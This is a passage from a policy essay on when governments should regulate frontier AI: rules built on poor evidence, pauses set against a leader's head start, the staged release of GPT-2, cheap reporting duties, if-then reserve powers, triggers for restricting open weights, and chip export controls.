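Rules based on poor evidence can become obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely irrelevant. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind R1. Legislators can't easily correct such mistakes. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should hold back from detailed rules but start hiring and gathering information now, because that work takes years.

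Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes a reply by the economist Joshua Gans. If people can learn about harms such as misinformation or lost jobs only by using AI, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption reveals the problems sooner. Gans accepts that this argument is weaker when nobody can reverse the rollout. The argument therefore supports trying out a closed model that its developer can withdraw much more than publishing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody understands.

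Using leverage can also weaken it. American chip controls sent customers to Huawei, and Just Security argues that restricting American open models would push developers towards Chinese ones, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This is a good reason to use leverage selectively, but not to leave all of it unused, because better algorithms and published weights will erode much of it anyway.

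A leading country that uses up its lead by pausing early can't use it again when its models are more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose rival is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after about 12 months.

Waiting for the ideal moment has its own risks. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a useful pause has to begin before the danger exceeds an agreed ceiling. It also has to satisfy

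d ≤ δ ≤ L

where δ is the length of the pause, d is the time safety research needs to make it safe to resume, and L is the length of the lead. In one of the paper's examples, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months, but the lead allows only 12. No starting date can solve that problem. The leader would need its rivals to pause too, and they would need ways to check one another that don't yet exist in reliable form.

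Sceptics can also point to warnings that came too early. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had published their own copy.

The alarm over GPT-2 was premature, and it gave people a reason to doubt later warnings. But delaying the model's release did little harm, and OpenAI could end the delay at any time. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Mythos Preview in 2026, which gave defenders a useful head start. These cases show that a temporary delay does limited damage when a warning is wrong and can be valuable when it is right, but two cases are too few to establish how often such warnings are right.

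Even preparation carries a risk of abuse. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with new powers may be too eager to use them, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract negotiation.

### What to do now and what to hold back

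Reporting duties, whistleblower protection, data-centre registers and skilled testing staff are worth having now under most assumptions, because they cost little and would help a government whether it later chose strict rules, light rules or none. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the United States abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. If AI progress stalled, much of this would be unnecessary, but the wasted money would be small compared with the harm that being unprepared could cause.

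Governments should also start early on anything that takes a long time to develop. Secure meters inside chips probably won't be widespread before 2032, and several of the chokepoints in the table may be gone by then. Governments should also keep the existing controls on the most advanced lithography machines, because they can lift the controls later but can hardly recover a machine they have allowed a factory to buy.

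Governments would do better to prepare more burdensome powers in advance and hold them in reserve. These include blocking a training run, forbidding the release of a model's weights and joining an international pause. Legislators could write them as if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Heim and Pilz similarly want governments to prepare ways of delaying a capability's spread before they need them, especially where attack is much easier than defence.

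The trigger for restricting open weights has to come early enough to be useful. Suppose a law restricts them once a model can substantially help novices with laboratory work on pathogens. If only an open model can trigger the law, the restriction comes too late to stop the first copies. If a closed model can trigger it, officials may have only two to eight months before an open model catches up, which is enough time to apply an existing law but hardly enough to write one.

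The right time for other measures depends on events abroad. Refusing to sell finished chips to China, for example, will do more to help Huawei once it has enough memory. An American ban on open weights would achieve little alone, but a joint ban with China could be effective. The two governments could begin, as Barnett suggests, by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Monitoring inference can wait until a model is dangerous enough to justify the intrusion, provided engineers have developed the tools by then.

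Governments also need to decide when to give up a control. Once a capability can run on ordinary computers, restricting it mostly burdens honest users. But officials should check for themselves that a control has become useless before lifting it. In 2002, the US government relied on the industry's claims and raised its supercomputer limit too soon.
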